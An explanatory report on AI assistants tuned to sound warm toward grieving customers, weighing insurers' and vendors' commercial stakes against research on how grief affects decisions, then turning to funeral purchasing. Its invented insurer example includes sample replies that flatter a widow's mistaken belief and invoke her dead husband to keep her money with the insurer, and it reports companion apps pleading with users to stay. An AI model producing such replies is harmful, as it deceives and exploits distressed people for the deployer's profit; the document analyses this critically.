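# Emotionally tuned AI assistants for people in distress and the risk of exploitation

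## Emotionally tuned assistants and the companies that deploy them

An emotionally tuned assistant is an AI assistant that a company has deliberately set to sound warm, caring or consoling. Warmth here means how strongly the wording leads a reader to infer good intentions, friendliness and trustworthiness. Insurers, funeral homes, bereavement services and makers of companion apps now use such assistants to communicate with people in distress, either directly or through staff who write with the assistants' help. Distress here means acute grief, sadness, anxiety or fear, whether or not it amounts to an illness. Many of the people these companies serve this way have financial decisions to make, and the company often gains more from one choice than from another.

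An emotionally tuned assistant can fail customers in at least four ways. It can agree with a customer who is mistaken (sycophancy), bypass the customer's judgement (manipulation), abuse the customer's trust to obtain a transaction that a court would set aside (undue influence), or take unfair advantage of the customer's situation (exploitation). Tone affects all four because warm wording encourages customers to trust the assistant, whether or not the company has earned that trust.

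### How an assistant gets its tone

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train a model on an enormous body of writing. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The developers then train it further on examples of helpful conversation to make it an assistant. To answer a customer, the model takes in the conversation so far, computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same process produces both the tone of a reply, such as the sympathy in "I'm so sorry", and its information, such as an interest rate.

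A company that deploys an assistant to its customers can set the tone most easily with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. An insurer might instruct the assistant to offer condolences, avoid jargon and never sound as if it doubts a claim. These instructions become part of the text from which the model predicts its reply. They do not change the model's weights, so the company can rewrite them in an afternoon. Customers usually do not see the system prompt, so they cannot tell whether the instruction to be kind came with another to mention a product.

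Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on chosen examples, such as a few thousand claims letters in a consoling voice. The developer can always do this, and a deploying company can too if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or publishes the weights. The effects are harder to confine than those of a written instruction. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and which Anthropic uses in training, reports that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often changes it broadly. It gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this does not serve the person. Such a model might generalise towards protecting itself over meeting people's needs.

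Askell and colleagues also distinguish three parties whose wishes count: Anthropic, the companies that build products on its models (called "operators"), and the users who talk to those products. The distinction matters because each party can want a different tone, and the user has the least say in most commercial settings.

Some products let users adjust how warm an assistant sounds. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates ChatGPT's warmth setting to December 2025. Users can turn warmth or enthusiasm up or down, but OpenAI decides which settings exist and what "warmer" means. *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, illustrates the setting with two answers to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. The warm answer opens with "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practice out loud and curiosity about the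 team. The neutral one lists company research, rehearsed responses, relevant examples, questions about the role and a check on logistics. The answers differ in content as well as tone, since the warm one leaves out the research and the logistics. One pair of samples is weak evidence, but it suggests that users who ask for a warmer tone may also get different content, and there is experimental evidence that training a model for warmth can make it less accurate.

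### From claims emails to simulations of the dead

Allstate, a large American insurer, is the best-documented case. Its chief information officer, Zulfi Jeevanjee, described the company's AI writing tool to Kell (2025), in *How Allstate’s CIO is leaning on gen AI*. Allstate built the tool, tried it on 50 employees and then gave it to all 14,000 who investigate claims. It removes needless insurance jargon from the roughly 50,000 messages Allstate sends customers each day and makes the language more empathetic. Later in 2025, the chief executive, Tom Wilson, told an audience in Chicago that 15,000 customer service agents were using AI to write emails about claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025), Wilson added that the company needed fewer new hires as a result.

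Allstate and press reports disagree about how much of the writing the AI does. The Wall Street Journal quoted Jeevanjee as saying that claims agents still check the emails for accuracy but no longer write them. After the news site Futurism repeated the story, an Allstate spokesperson asked it to delete the article. Tangermann recounts in *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec* that the spokesperson then sent a table of Jeevanjee's quotations to alter or remove. Allstate said that employees draft and send every customer email and can choose to use AI to improve clarity. The Journal corrected the number of insurance representatives and the name of a vendor that estimates repair costs, but did not change the quotations. Wilson's remark in Chicago fits Jeevanjee's version better than the spokesperson's. In both versions, an employee is responsible for the email before it goes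 out.

Human review of the AI's messages may not last. In January 2025 Jeevanjee told Kell that Allstate was being cautious, but would at some point let AI hold the conversation with a human in the background. By autumn 2026 the company had a customer service agent called Ask Allstate and planned to introduce a personal assistant for customers early in 2027, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*. The new assistant will run on an AI system called ALLIE, which Wilson told investors now handles millions of service calls, according to *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Allstate (2026) still counts 23,000 claims professionals. But an employee can catch a bad sentence in an email before sending it, which is harder to do in a live conversation.

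Life insurers, by contrast, pay an outside firm to support the bereaved. The best known of these firms is Empathy. MetLife's *Bereavement services* explains that Empathy's service comes with one of its life insurance plans, and Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Equitable adds digital bereavement support to life policies* describes a similar arrangement at no extra cost to the policyholder. Families get an app and human "care managers" who help with funerals, closing accounts and settling the estate. Empathy's *AI built for life's hardest moments looks different* (2026) describes AI tools that support those staff and an AI feature that lets people rehearse difficult conversations. The service therefore combines AI with human support, and families can reach a person much of the time.

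Funeral homes can also buy assistants. Director's Corner (2025) sells one named Ask Mort, which stores the home's price information, imitates its "brand voice" and passes conversations to staff. Dialzara's *AI Answering Service for Funeral Homes* advertises a telephone assistant that answers "with warmth and empathy". These descriptions come from the vendors and do not include how many homes have bought the products. In the magazine article *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, a spokesperson for the National Funeral Directors Association mentions AI for administration and obituaries, and describes simulations of the dead as far from a standard offering.

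Those simulations come mostly from elsewhere. Some mourners build them on companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend or partner. The same article describes a laboratory technician, Anthony, who spent $30 on a version of a dead cousin, supplied it with memories and images, and still talks to it almost two years later. Specialist firms build replicas from messages, voice notes and questionnaires, but the founder of one of the better-known firms, You, Only Virtual, says it has only thousands of users. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit matters more than complete factual accuracy in making a simulation feel real.

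### What the companies stand to gain

An adviser has a conflict of interest when they could gain from giving advice that may be worse for the person advised, whether or not they act on it. The companies above have four kinds of stake, and several have more than one.

Selling more is the easiest to document, because companies advertise it. Kell describes a second Allstate tool, a "sidekick" that listens to customers' calls and guides the sales agent. If a caller mentions that the basement has flooded a few times and the agent does not follow up, the tool prompts the agent to ask about flood protection. Thirty employees were using it in January 2025, and Allstate planned to extend it to 20,000. The prompt may well be good advice, since someone with a wet basement plausibly needs flood cover, but it also helps Allstate sell a policy. Dialzara warns funeral homes that unanswered calls send families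 to competitors. Empathy's *Beneficiary support that goes beyond a payout*, written for insurers, calls the 98% of beneficiaries who do not become policyholders a "missed opportunity" and promises three times the usual number of strong sales leads. These are undated marketing figures, and Empathy does not credit AI for them, but they show that insurers are buying sales leads as well as support for the bereaved.

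An insurer can also gain by paying out less, and a claimant who feels well treated might accept a low offer or drop an appeal. Neither Kell's reporting nor Hemenway's suggests that Allstate uses tone to reduce payouts. In Hemenway (2026), *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE*, Wilson forecast lower expenses and greater accuracy in claims, and greater accuracy could raise payments as easily as lower them. The cost of handling a claim is also separate from the amount paid. The 35% cut in claims operations costs that Empathy advertises comes from fewer telephone calls and does not reduce payments to beneficiaries.

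Companion apps need to keep users engaged, because a user who leaves stops paying. Some answer a user's goodbye with an emotional appeal to stay. *How AI Is Changing the Way Humans Grieve*, from the University of Virginia School of Data Science, relays scholars' warnings that designing for engagement could encourage dependency when mourners need to heal. In at least one exchange, however, a chatbot did not press the user to stay. When Anthony told the simulated cousin that he was thinking of letting go, the chatbot replied in a folksy drawl that the idea might be wise. Insurers also want to keep people, over a longer period. According to a case study by Empathy, New York Life hoped to build long-term relationships with beneficiaries, who might otherwise deal with the company only once. The service offers them the option of talking to one of the insurer's agents.

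Users' private data is also at stake. People in distress disclose a great deal, and a simulation of a dead relative cannot work without private material. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* mentions emails, photographs and voice recordings. Whoever holds that material could use it to improve a product or to target advertising, including advertising in the dead person's voice. The company Empathy promises not to simulate the dead, not to use personal data to exploit the vulnerability of grief, and to learn from its users only in aggregate. These commitments are clear, but the company set them itself, and customers have little means of checking whether it keeps them.

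### The case for warmth

None of this makes a cold assistant preferable. Futurism's *Denied by an Algorithm* quotes Jeevanjee's complaint that the old Allstate emails were full of jargon and not very empathetic, and that frustrated agents communicated badly. He described the AI's versions as less accusatory. Someone who has to answer questions about how their house just burned down has good reason to prefer an email that does not read like an interrogation. Clear wording also helps people claim what the insurer owes them.

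It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from warmth. Jeevanjee told Kell that the tool had improved a measure of customer experience, but did not name the measure or give the size of the gain. A company could cut jargon without adding empathy, but this tool does both, so even a large gain would not show which change customers liked.

Bereaved people also need practical help, because settling a relative's affairs takes a long time. Empathy estimates 420 hours over 13 months on one page, and 20 hours a week for 12.5 months, or more than 1,000 hours, on another. With either estimate, a patient guide that is available at night has real value. Empathy also reports, from its own research with more than 6,000 people in the US, the UK and Canada, that seven in ten grieving people did not get the support they needed from traditional systems. Empathy sells grief support, so it has an interest in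 that number. Still, it would be wrong to compare a warm machine only with an attentive friend, because the alternative is often a call centre that has closed for the day.

### The insurer example

An invented case, with a structure based on a real product called the retained asset account, can be used to compare good and bad uses of the same tone. When a life insurance benefit comes due, the insurer keeps the money and credits it to an interest-bearing account in the beneficiary's name, which the beneficiary can draw on much like a bank account. Until the money is withdrawn, the insurer invests it and profits from the difference between what it earns and the interest it pays.

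Retained asset accounts are common. Bisco and Gradisher (2025), in *Retained Asset Accounts*, counted 613,615 of them in the United States in 2022, holding about $27.5 billion at an average interest rate of 1.16%. About 41% of the insurers that offered the accounts made them the default where the law allowed. MetLife introduced them in 1984 for a respectable reason. Research had found that beneficiaries wanted, among other things, to put off decisions at a vulnerable time. Bisco and Gradisher also point out that the accounts have paid more than the average savings account, which paid 0.06% for several years in the 2010s. However, federal deposit insurance does not cover them, and about a quarter are still open after four full years.

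In the example, all of whose figures are invented, an insurer owes a widow $200,000. Its own account pays 1% a year. A comparable account elsewhere, equally safe and equally easy to draw on, pays 4%. If she leaves the whole sum with the insurer for a year, the cost to her before tax is

$200,000 × (4% − 1%) = $6,000.

She would receive $2,000 in interest instead of $8,000. Taking a month to think would cost her only about $500, so a short delay does little harm. Leaving the money there for four years, with interest compounding annually, would cost her nearly $26,000. The insurer's gain may differ from her loss because it depends on what the insurer earns by investing the money. Of the categories above, the insurer's stake is closest to selling more, because the account is a product that the widow pays for in forgone interest.

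In this example, a widow writes to the insurer's assistant that her husband died three weeks ago. She believes the money has to stay in the insurer's account, and she asks what to do next. She is mistaken, as she normally would be in a real case. *Retained Asset Accounts and Life Insurance* (2010), a consumer alert from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, explains that a beneficiary can withdraw the entire sum at any time and may earn more under another payout option.

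Here are four replies that the assistant might give.

1. Plain and complete: "You do not have to keep the money with us. You can take the full $200,000 now, or leave it in our account and withdraw it whenever you like. Our account pays 1% a year, which is $2,000 in the first year. Comparable accounts elsewhere pay 4%, which is $8,000. There is no deadline for deciding."

2. Warm, with the same content: "I'm so sorry about your husband. Please don't feel you have to sort this out today; there is no deadline. You don't have to keep the money with us. You can take the full $200,000 now, or leave it in our account and withdraw it whenever you like. So that you have the whole picture: our account pays 1% a year, or $2,000 in the first year, and comparable accounts elsewhere pay 4%, or $8,000."

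3. Warm, and agreeing with her mistake: "I'm so sorry about your husband. Yes, you've understood it correctly, the money has to stay in our account, so that is one thing you needn't worry about. It is already earning interest, and you can draw on it for anything you need."

4. Warm, and invoking her husband's wishes: "I'm so sorry about your husband. You can move the money whenever you like. But he chose us because he wanted you to be looked after, and keeping it here would be a way of honouring that. Shall I set the account up for you now?"

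The insurer's file shows that the husband bought the policy and named his wife as the beneficiary, but not where he wanted her to keep the money. The example doesn't show how the agreement with her mistake, or the appeal to her husband, got into the wording. The insurer might have asked for such wording in the system prompt, or it might be a side effect of fine-tuning that nobody at the company intended.

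An appeal much like the one to the husband appears in real insurance copy. MetLife's web page *Beneficiary Claim Assistance for OFEGLI* has a passage that begins "Your loved one trusted MetLife", and the next sentence recommends the company's own retained asset account as the best place for the money. The page lists an initial interest rate of 2.00% and a guaranteed minimum of 0.50%. MetLife discloses in the small print that it expects to make a profit on these accounts. Nothing on the page indicates that an AI wrote it.

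## How grief, sadness and anxiety affect decisions

The widow in the insurer example is choosing where to keep $200,000 three weeks after her husband's death. Many people would assume she is in no state to choose well, and psychologists have tested versions of that assumption in two ways. Some have tested bereaved people's attention, memory and speed, and occasionally their choices about money. Others have made volunteers sad, anxious or stressed in a laboratory and observed their decisions. Studies of bereaved people examine the right population but rarely show that grief caused any differences they find. Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers decide at random who gets upset, but sadness induced by a film is a poor approximation of grief over a husband's death.

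### Attention and speed in the first year

Executive function is the set of abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold back a first response. In *Neuropsychological correlates of early grief in bereaved older adults*, Hoffmann, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested it, along with memory, language and speed. They compared 93 bereaved people, all but one of whom had lost someone within the past year, with 43 people of similar age and education who had no recent bereavement. Participants were 50 to 87 years old. The researchers divided the bereaved group at a score of 30 on the Inventory of Complicated Grief, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 76, into 44 people with intense grief and 49 with milder grief.

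The people with intense grief did worse than both other groups on two timed tests. In Trails B, people draw a line that alternates between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B...). In the digit symbol test, they use a key to match symbols to digits. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for depression, which can itself slow people down, but differences in language and overall cognitive scores disappeared.

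The effects are small, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. Taking ten seconds longer on Trails B was associated with scoring about two points higher on the grief questionnaire, and the average scores of all three groups were in the normal range. The researchers tested nine measures for a link with the severity of grief, and counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than one time in 20. With nine comparisons, a cautious reader would use a threshold of about 0.0056 (0.05 divided by nine). The Trails B result, at 0.003, meets that threshold, but the digit symbol result, at 0.04, does not.

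The digit symbol result looked stronger among the 53 people whose loss was no more than six months old, and there was no clear link among the rest. That would fit a temporary slowing in acute grief, when the widow is likely to be using an insurer's assistant. But this is a subgroup finding, and nobody tested these people before the death. People who were already slower, or who had a history of depression, may grieve more intensely.

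A larger study found an even smaller effect. Hall, Reynolds and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive functioning in complicated grief*, tested 335 people with complicated grief who had volunteered for a treatment trial. Complicated grief is an earlier name for roughly what psychiatrists now call prolonged grief disorder, in which intense yearning and distress last at least six months and disrupt daily life. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that it affects 7% to 10% of bereaved older adults. On a 30-point cognitive screening test, the people with complicated grief averaged 26.5 and a comparison group of 250 averaged 27.1, after adjustment for age, sex and education. Whether someone had complicated grief explained 1.3% of the variation in scores, while age explained 9.3%.

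Hall and colleagues found lower scores for attention and for visuospatial tasks such as drawing a clock, but no difference in executive function. This does not necessarily contradict the later result, because half of their participants had lost someone at least two years earlier, and a short dementia screening test can miss slowing that a timed test would detect. Many people in the comparison group were spouses and friends of patients with Huntington's or Alzheimer's disease, and the strain of caregiving could have lowered their scores and hidden part of the difference between the groups.

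Grief may interfere with thinking mostly when something brings the dead person to mind. *Neuropsychological correlates of complicated grief in older spousally bereaved adults* (O'Connor and Arizmendi, 2014) compared 76 people, who were either widowed with complicated grief, widowed without it, or married. They took a version of the Stroop test in which people count the words on a screen and try to ignore their meaning. Some words were neutral, and others were grief-related words that the participants had supplied. The people with complicated grief answered more slowly when the words related to grief, but not when they were neutral. The three groups did equally well on tests of working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and of switching between rules. The study excluded anyone with major depression, so depression is unlikely to explain the slower answers.

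O'Connor and Arizmendi measured reaction times to single words in people with a lasting disorder, so their result is hard to apply directly to the assistant's fourth reply, which tells the widow that keeping the money with the insurer would honour her husband. The second reply also mentions him, as would any decent letter of condolence. The result gives some reason to keep the important numbers away from the most emotional sentence, but it doesn't suggest that a condolence prevents a widow from comparing 1% with 4%.

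*Widowhood Impairs Emotional Cognition Among Elderly* similarly found that widowed older people had more trouble than others holding sad and angry material in working memory, but only if they also had a high level of depression or anxiety.

### Changes over several years

Testing the same people more than once helps separate the effects of grief from earlier differences. Saavedra Perez, Ikram and colleagues (2018), in *Prolonged Grief and Cognitive Decline*, followed 3,126 middle-aged and older people in Rotterdam for about seven years. At the start, 2,582 were not grieving, 418 had normal grief and 126 had prolonged grief disorder. People with prolonged grief disorder declined more cognitively than those who were not grieving, most clearly in memory for a list of words. Normal grief was not associated with greater decline.

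Saavedra's thesis, which reprints the paper, gives the size of the extra decline as a Cohen's d of 0.17 to 0.21, depending on the test. Cohen's d expresses the gap between two groups relative to how much individuals differ anyway:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically fall from their average. By convention, researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 42% of the people in the worse group do better than the average person in the other group.

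Even that small decline is not certain. Some of the results lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for anxiety disorders or included people with major depression. About a third of those tested at the start had no usable follow-up, and these people were older and had lower initial scores. The people with prolonged grief were already slower on one test at the start, so an early, unnoticed decline might have made it harder for them to recover from a loss, rather than prolonged grief causing the decline.

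Most bereaved people never develop prolonged grief disorder, so the reassuring findings on normal grief are more useful here. An earlier paper in Saavedra's thesis compared 5,501 people at a single point in time. Those with normal grief scored 28.2 on a 30-point test of general cognition, against 28.0 for those who were not grieving. The difference is trivial, but it favours the grieving group, contrary to the stereotype. Neither paper provides much evidence about the third week of grief, however, because the disorder requires six months of symptoms and the Rotterdam researchers counted people with severe but more recent grief among the normal grievers.

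*Resource or crisis* (Cabaraban, Bordone and Weber, 2025) used six rounds of a European survey of nearly 73,000 people aged 50 or over. It tracked changes in each person's results, which removes the influence of stable traits such as schooling. Men who lost a spouse while still in paid work became less fluent at producing words. Women who were homemakers when their husbands died did worse afterwards, especially at recalling words. Retired men and women showed neither decline. If these patterns hold up, a widow's daily circumstances matter as much as the bereavement, and a rule that treats all widows as impaired would be wrong for a large share of them.

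Brain research does not settle how grief affects decisions. *The nature of grief* describes "a conspicuous lack of robust findings" after some 20 years of work on grief, with key results that nobody has replicated. Companies and critics therefore have little evidence for claims based on "the grieving brain".

### Choices about money after a loss

*Assessment of different components of executive function in grief* (Fernández-Alcántara, Pérez-García and colleagues, 2016) used the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that is closer to a financial decision than a test of speed is. A player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks offer large wins but even larger losses, and the other two offer smaller wins and smaller losses that leave the player ahead. The player has to learn from the results which decks are good.

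The researchers tested 38 people in Spain, with an average age of 43, who had all lost someone more than six months before, and split them into two groups of 19 by the intensity of their grief. Each person's score was the number of cards they drew from good decks minus the number they drew from bad ones. People with milder grief averaged 20.3, or about 60 of their 100 cards from good decks. People with more intense grief averaged −1.0, or about 50 cards, so as a group they did no better than chance. The difference of about 21 points is 0.88 of the standard deviation of about 24 (d = 0.88).

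The two groups performed similarly over the first 40 cards, when players were still guessing. They differed over the last 60, when players had seen enough to choose based on known risks. Fernández-Alcántara and colleagues concluded that intense grief is related to poorer decisions under risk but not to flexibility, inhibition or working memory.

The second half of that conclusion is weak. The people with intense grief also did somewhat worse on all three of those tests, with d between 0.37 and 0.48. With only 19 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.66, so the study could easily have missed a moderate impairment in these abilities. The reported d of 0.88 may also be too high, because small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. The groups also differed in ways other than grief. Those with intense grief were more depressed,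 and eight of them had lost a child, compared with three in the other group.

Whether the card game resembles the widow's choice depends on what the assistant tells her. Players of the game don't know the odds and must pay to discover them. The first two replies in the insurer example state both interest rates and the yearly amounts, so she has nothing to discover. The third leaves out the rates, and unlike the players, she can't learn from experience, because a bank statement doesn't list the interest she could have earned elsewhere.

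Grief could also cost people money by making them impatient. Most people value a payment less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Maccallum and Bonanno (2015), in *Economics of losing a loved one*, measured discounting in 75 Americans who had lost a parent, partner or sibling one to three years earlier. Participants chose repeatedly between a smaller sum today and $14 or $100 after a delay of one day to one year. The researchers converted each person's choices into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 would mean that a delayed payment keeps its full value however long the wait.

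For the $100 payment, the 21 people who met the criteria for prolonged grief disorder scored 0.49 on average, and the other 54 scored 0.69. Grief symptoms explained 12.5% of the variation in scores beyond what age explained, and depression did not account for the link. For the $14 payment, the link was weaker and no longer significant after the researchers controlled for depression.

Maccallum and Bonanno's study is the best direct evidence that intense grief goes with impatience about money, but the choices in it were hypothetical. Everyone in the sample was bereaved, so the study compares people with more and fewer symptoms and cannot show whether bereaved people are more impatient than others. Impatient people might also have more trouble recovering from a loss.

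One plausible explanation is that people with prolonged grief find the future hard to picture. The Association for Psychological Science's *Gone but Not Forgotten* describes a study in which people with complicated grief had difficulty imagining specific future events, except when the events involved the partner they had lost. To someone with this difficulty, a later $6,000 may feel less real than a way of honouring a husband. This explanation of the fourth reply is speculative because the study did not involve money.

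### Sadness from a film clip

In an experiment, researchers can make sure the emotion comes before the decision. They typically assign people at random to watch a sad or a neutral film scene, then offer them a choice unrelated to it. Any difference between the groups' choices, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the scene they watched.

A well-known finding, called the misery-is-not-miserly effect, is that sad people pay more for things. It contradicts several theories, which predict that a bad mood makes everything look less valuable. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, repeated the original 2004 experiment with some changes. They showed 111 students about 12 minutes of either *Steel Magnolias*, a film with a famously sad scene, or a nature documentary. The students then saw a reusable water bottle and made 28 choices between it and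 an amount of cash, which rose from $0.50 to $14. The amount at which a student switched to cash measured how much they valued the bottle. Each student left with either the bottle or the money, so the choices were real.

Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 on average and neutral students at $5.35, an effect size (d) of 0.40. The effect in the 2004 experiment, which used a scene from *The Champ* and a set of highlighter pens, was 0.49. Garg and colleagues pooled the two experiments and got a d of 0.43. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen sad student would value the item more highly than a randomly chosen neutral student about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

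The pooled estimate is less certain than it sounds, because it rests on two experiments, both with university students and both co-authored by Lerner. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.12 to 0.77, or from barely noticeable to large. Under a stricter pooling method, which allows the true effect to differ between settings, the result fell just short of statistical significance. Garg and colleagues call for larger studies with more varied participants. The effect probably exists among students who have just watched a sad film, but these experiments don't show how far it extends to someone choosing a coffin. There is direct evidence about funeral purchases.

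The experiment also tested whether sad people buy things to make up for a feeling of loss. If they do, another comfort should reduce the effect, so the researchers offered half of the students buttered popcorn and a drink during the film. The snacks made no difference to the prices. Garg and colleagues suspect that helplessness may matter more than loss, and point to earlier work in which giving sad people an active choice made them feel less helpless and reduced their tendency to overeat. If they are right, taking decisions away from sad customers to protect them could make things worse, although none of the participants in that research were bereaved customers.

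Sadness also makes people impatient. *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (Lerner, Li and Weber, 2013) reports three experiments in which people were randomly assigned to a sad or neutral state and offered a choice between money now and more money later. To avoid a three-month wait, the typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money than the typical neutral one. For example, if the neutral participant would take no less than $100 today, the sad one would take $66 to $87.

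People whom the researchers had made to feel disgusted were no more impatient than people in a neutral state, so the effect does not come from feeling bad in general. In the third experiment, sadness made people want something immediately but did not make them more impatient about delays in general. Economists call this present bias. A person with present bias gives extra weight to today but is not unusually bothered by waiting six months instead of three.

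Present bias could matter to the widow even though she can withdraw the money from either account at any time. Opening an account elsewhere takes effort today, while the reward, about $500 a month, comes later. Someone who gives extra weight to today would be inclined to leave the money where it is and accept the fourth reply's offer to set up the insurer's account "now". This is an extrapolation, because Lerner and colleagues varied the dates of payments, not the amount of paperwork.

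The film experiments are weaker evidence about mourning. They induced what psychologists call incidental sadness, which comes from something unrelated to the choice. The widow's sadness is about the same death that brought her the money, and she may have good reasons to care what happens to it that a student offered a water bottle does not have. Her grief will also last for months and include more than sadness. Maccallum and Bonanno cite research in which hopeless, depressed people were more impatient about money, and other research in which people who had lost the ability to feel pleasure were less impatient, perhaps because immediate rewards no longer attracted them. Grief can involve both hopelessness and numbness, and the film experiments can't show which would affect her decisions more.

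### Anxiety and advice

The most important question for an emotionally tuned assistant is whether distress changes how people treat advice. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reported eight experiments in which anxious people sought advice more often than people in a neutral state and relied on it more. Other negative emotions did not have the same effect. According to the paper, anxiety lowers people's confidence in their own judgement, which makes them turn to others. The paper also reported that anxious people failed to tell good advice from bad, or an adviser with a conflict of interest from one without.

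If all this were true, an anxious customer would rely on the assistant, would not notice if its advice was poor, and would give that advice no less weight on learning that the company profits from it. Disclosing conflicts of interest, a common legal safeguard, would then do little to protect such customers.

There are strong reasons not to rely on this paper. According to Many Co-Authors' *Anxiety, Advice, And The Ability To Discern*, Gino's two co-authors on the paper, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer, both say that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments and that they do not know about the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce the published results of any of the eight. One once had access to the raw data for one experiment but no longer does.

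The five include the experiment on conflicts of interest and one of the three on telling good advice from bad. Those two findings matter most for a company's assistant. The entries in Many Co-Authors do not show that the results are false, and researchers lose old data for innocent reasons. But the co-authors cannot vouch for results they cannot check, and they have added no explanation or replication plan to the page. It makes sense to use the paper as a source of good hypotheses but to give its findings no weight as evidence.

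*Social learning under acute stress* (Cingl, 2018) found no effect of stress on how people learn from others. The experiment put 140 people through either a stressful procedure or a calm version of it. In the stressful version, participants did a mock job interview in front of a committee, then counted down aloud from 4,578 in steps of 17. Hormone levels, heart rates and a mood questionnaire all confirmed that the procedure caused stress.

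Before and after the procedure, participants played a guessing game. A computer picked one of two bags of blue and yellow marbles, and participants saw marbles drawn from it and estimated the probability that it was each bag. In one round, for example, the "blue" bag held seven blue marbles and two yellow ones, and the "yellow" bag held the reverse. Someone who sees one blue marble drawn should raise the probability of the blue bag from 50% to 7/9, or about 78%. After a few draws, participants also saw which bag other players thought more likely. Because the correct answer follows from probability theory, Cingl could measure how much weight people gave to the marbles and how much to other people's opinions.

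Contrary to Cingl's expectation, stressed people did not follow others more, and their estimates were no less accurate. The experiment does not directly test the 2012 claims, because stress is not quite the same as anxiety, and the other players were strangers with no more expertise than the participant and nothing to sell. Some earlier studies also suggest the opposite. In one, Navy students under threat of tear gas became more willing to accept a partner's opinion, although Cingl notes that the study did not establish that the students were actually stressed. Cingl's result does at least rule out the simple idea that any kind of upset makes people follow whoever they hear from next.

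The little evidence there is on trust among bereaved people suggests that grieving customers cannot be assumed to be unusually trusting. Difficulty trusting others is a symptom of prolonged grief. When Maccallum and Bonanno looked at individual symptoms, this was the one most closely related to impatience about money, with a correlation of 0.46 in size (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, since a person who does not trust others has a good reason to take $50 today over a promise of $100 next year. Some grieving customers may therefore be unusually suspicious, and an assistant's warmth might overcome a suspicion that was protecting them. This remains a guess, because none of the studies in this section gave bereaved people any advice.

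### Why "distressed people cannot decide" is false

A widow whose grief is intense may be somewhat slower than usual at switching between tasks and at keeping her attention on them. If her grief remains intense for more than six months, she is more likely than other bereaved people to prefer money now to money later, and perhaps to choose badly when she has to discover the risks for herself. These findings are correlations, mostly from small samples, and the cognitive tests were mostly of older people. There is better evidence that sadness causes people to pay more and to give up money to avoid waiting, but only for short-lived moods in a laboratory. No reliable evidence currently supports the claim that anxious people cannot recognise a self-interested adviser.

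These studies come nowhere near showing that she is unable to make decisions. Even in the card game, which produced the largest gap of any study above, a d of 0.88 implies that about one in five people with intense grief would do better than the average person with milder grief. The two groups overlap far more in the cognitive tests. "Distress" also covers states with different effects. Disgust did not make people impatient, and in the first 20 cards of Fernández-Alcántara and colleagues' game, the more anxious players did better.

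The assumption also draws attention away from ordinary reasons newly widowed people struggle with money. For *The business of death*, DiGiacomo, Lewis and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 Australian women over 65 several times after their husbands died. A heavy load of administration defined the early months, when the women were grieving deeply, and left them more vulnerable. *Qualitative Bereavement Experiences and Support in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a review of interview studies, reports that dealing with banks and financial advisers often made the emotional toll worse. Some widows were also managing money alone for the first time. As one put it, "I didn't have anything to do with the money". Such women need information and time, and perhaps someone to share the paperwork. Interview studies cannot show how common these problems are, but the difficulties they describe would trouble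 even someone with perfect scores on every test above.

The widow's mistake is of this ordinary kind. She believes the money has to stay in the insurer's account because nobody has told her otherwise. Either of the first two replies would correct her in a sentence. If the assistant sends the third instead, she will probably go on believing the money has to stay there, as would most people who were not grieving and had no reason to doubt their insurer.

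## What bereaved people do when they buy funerals

The funeral trade is the best-documented market in which grieving people buy from a sympathetic adviser with something to sell. A funeral director collects the body, consoles the family, explains what has to happen next and helps them choose a coffin, and usually earns more if the family spends more. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, investigated the trade in 2019 and 2020. Its *Funerals Market Investigation Final report* (2020) concluded that people arranging funerals generally do not use the basic commercial judgement they would bring to other expensive purchases. Unlike the laboratory studies of sadness, the investigation looked at real purchases, but all the advisers were human.

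### How customers choose a director

Much of the evidence comes from a survey that Ipsos MORI carried out for the CMA in 2019. According to the CMA's *Appendix C* (2020), interviewers spoke to 6,084 adults face to face in their homes. Of these, 279 had used a funeral director in the previous two years to arrange a funeral that nobody had paid for in advance. People agreed to the interview before they knew its subject, so the sample is unlikely to over-represent customers with a grievance.

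Only 17% had compared two or more funeral directors, though the sample was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 21%. Most people chose a firm that they or their family had used before, or that someone had recommended. When interviewers asked for the most important reason for their choice, 3% named value for money and 2% named price. About a quarter of the people who relied on a recommendation had learned nothing from it beyond the firm's name, contact details or rough location.

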